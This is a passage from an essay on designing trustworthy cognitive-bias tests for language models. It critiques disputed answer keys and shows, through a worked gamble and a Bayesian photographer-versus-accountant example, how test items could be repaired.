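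Training a model towards a disputed answer key could do similar damage. In one of Knipper and colleagues' examples, the choice is between 100 coins for certain and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of winning 200 coins and a 20 per cent chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, so they mark choosing the certain 100 as biased. A model trained on many such items could learn always to choose the option with the higher average payoff.

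If each coin were replaced with $1,000, the model would advise a family with savings of $60,000 to gamble. Economists often represent caution by valuing wealth according to its logarithm. On that assumption, the gamble is as good as having about $135,500 for certain, while the safe option leaves the family with $160,000, so the family should take the safe option.

### One item from start to finish

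Several researchers have proposed ways to make such tests more trustworthy. In Lin's framework, the evidence needed depends on the claim. If researchers use a model only as a tool for labelling text, they mainly need to show that its labels are accurate and consistent. If they claim that it has a psychological property, they also need to justify the content of the test, examine how the model produces its answers, and check how the scores relate to other measures. If they claim that it simulates people, they need to show that its answers match human data even when the wording changes.

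*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* turns the framework into six stages, from defining the claim to limiting the conclusions. Bean and colleagues' checklist adds a recommendation that designers report the strengths and limitations of any dataset they reuse, which could reveal many of the disputes about human experiments. But no checklist can establish which answer to a disputed question is right, so designers still have to defend the answer key.

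One of Knipper and colleagues' items describes two men, Benjamin, who is casually dressed, and James, who is formally dressed, and asks which is more likely to be a photographer. Google's Gemma 2 9B chose Benjamin, explaining that his baggy designer shirt and tattoos were more common in creative fields. The researchers marked this answer as biased and the option "It could be either" as unbiased. But that option would be true even if Benjamin were much more likely to be the photographer.

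To repair the item, a designer should first state how the two men came to be in the story. Suppose 100 photographers and 100 accountants attend a conference, and an organiser picks one of each at random. Sixty of the photographers and 20 of the accountants are casually dressed. The chance of picking a casual photographer and a formal accountant is 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48. The chance of picking a formal photographer and a casual accountant is 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08. Since one man is casual and the other formal, the probability that Benjamin is the photographer is

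0.48 / (0.48 + 0.08) ≈ 0.86

The designer can now change the numbers so that the stereotype is sometimes misleading. The table shows the correct answers for three versions and the answers of three imaginary models.

| Casually dressed | Correct | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 photographers, 20 accountants | 86% | 86% | 86% | 50% |
| 30 photographers, 30 accountants | 50% | 50% | 86% | 50% |
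| 20 photographers, 60 accountants | 14% | 14% | 86% | 50% |
| Average error | | 0 points | 36 points | 24 points |

Model A uses the figures, Model B follows the stereotype, and Model C always treats the two men as equally likely. With only the first version, nobody could tell A from B. Under the original answer key, C would look like the best reasoner.

The designer should then write perhaps 20 stories with the same structure, some about invented occupations that carry no stereotype. The order of the men should vary, and the prompt should not name the bias, since naming an experiment can change a model's answers. It also helps to choose the final set of stories before testing any model, as *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) did with 30 of Malberg and colleagues' items. The sample size is the 20 stories, however many replies the designer collects.

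Standards other than accuracy can also be defensible. An employer might not want a model to act on guesses about people's occupations from their clothes, even when the guesses are good. Because this rule concerns conduct, the designer should test it with a separate question, such as which man the organiser should ask to photograph the event without first checking what he does. A model could correctly put the probability at 86 per cent and still advise the organiser to ask both men what they do.

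Comparing models with people would require human answers to the same 20 stories, and evidence that an answer means the same thing from a person as from a model. The designer could then report accuracy, conduct and similarity to people as separate figures and let each user decide which one matters, much as STEER lets its users choose a rubric.
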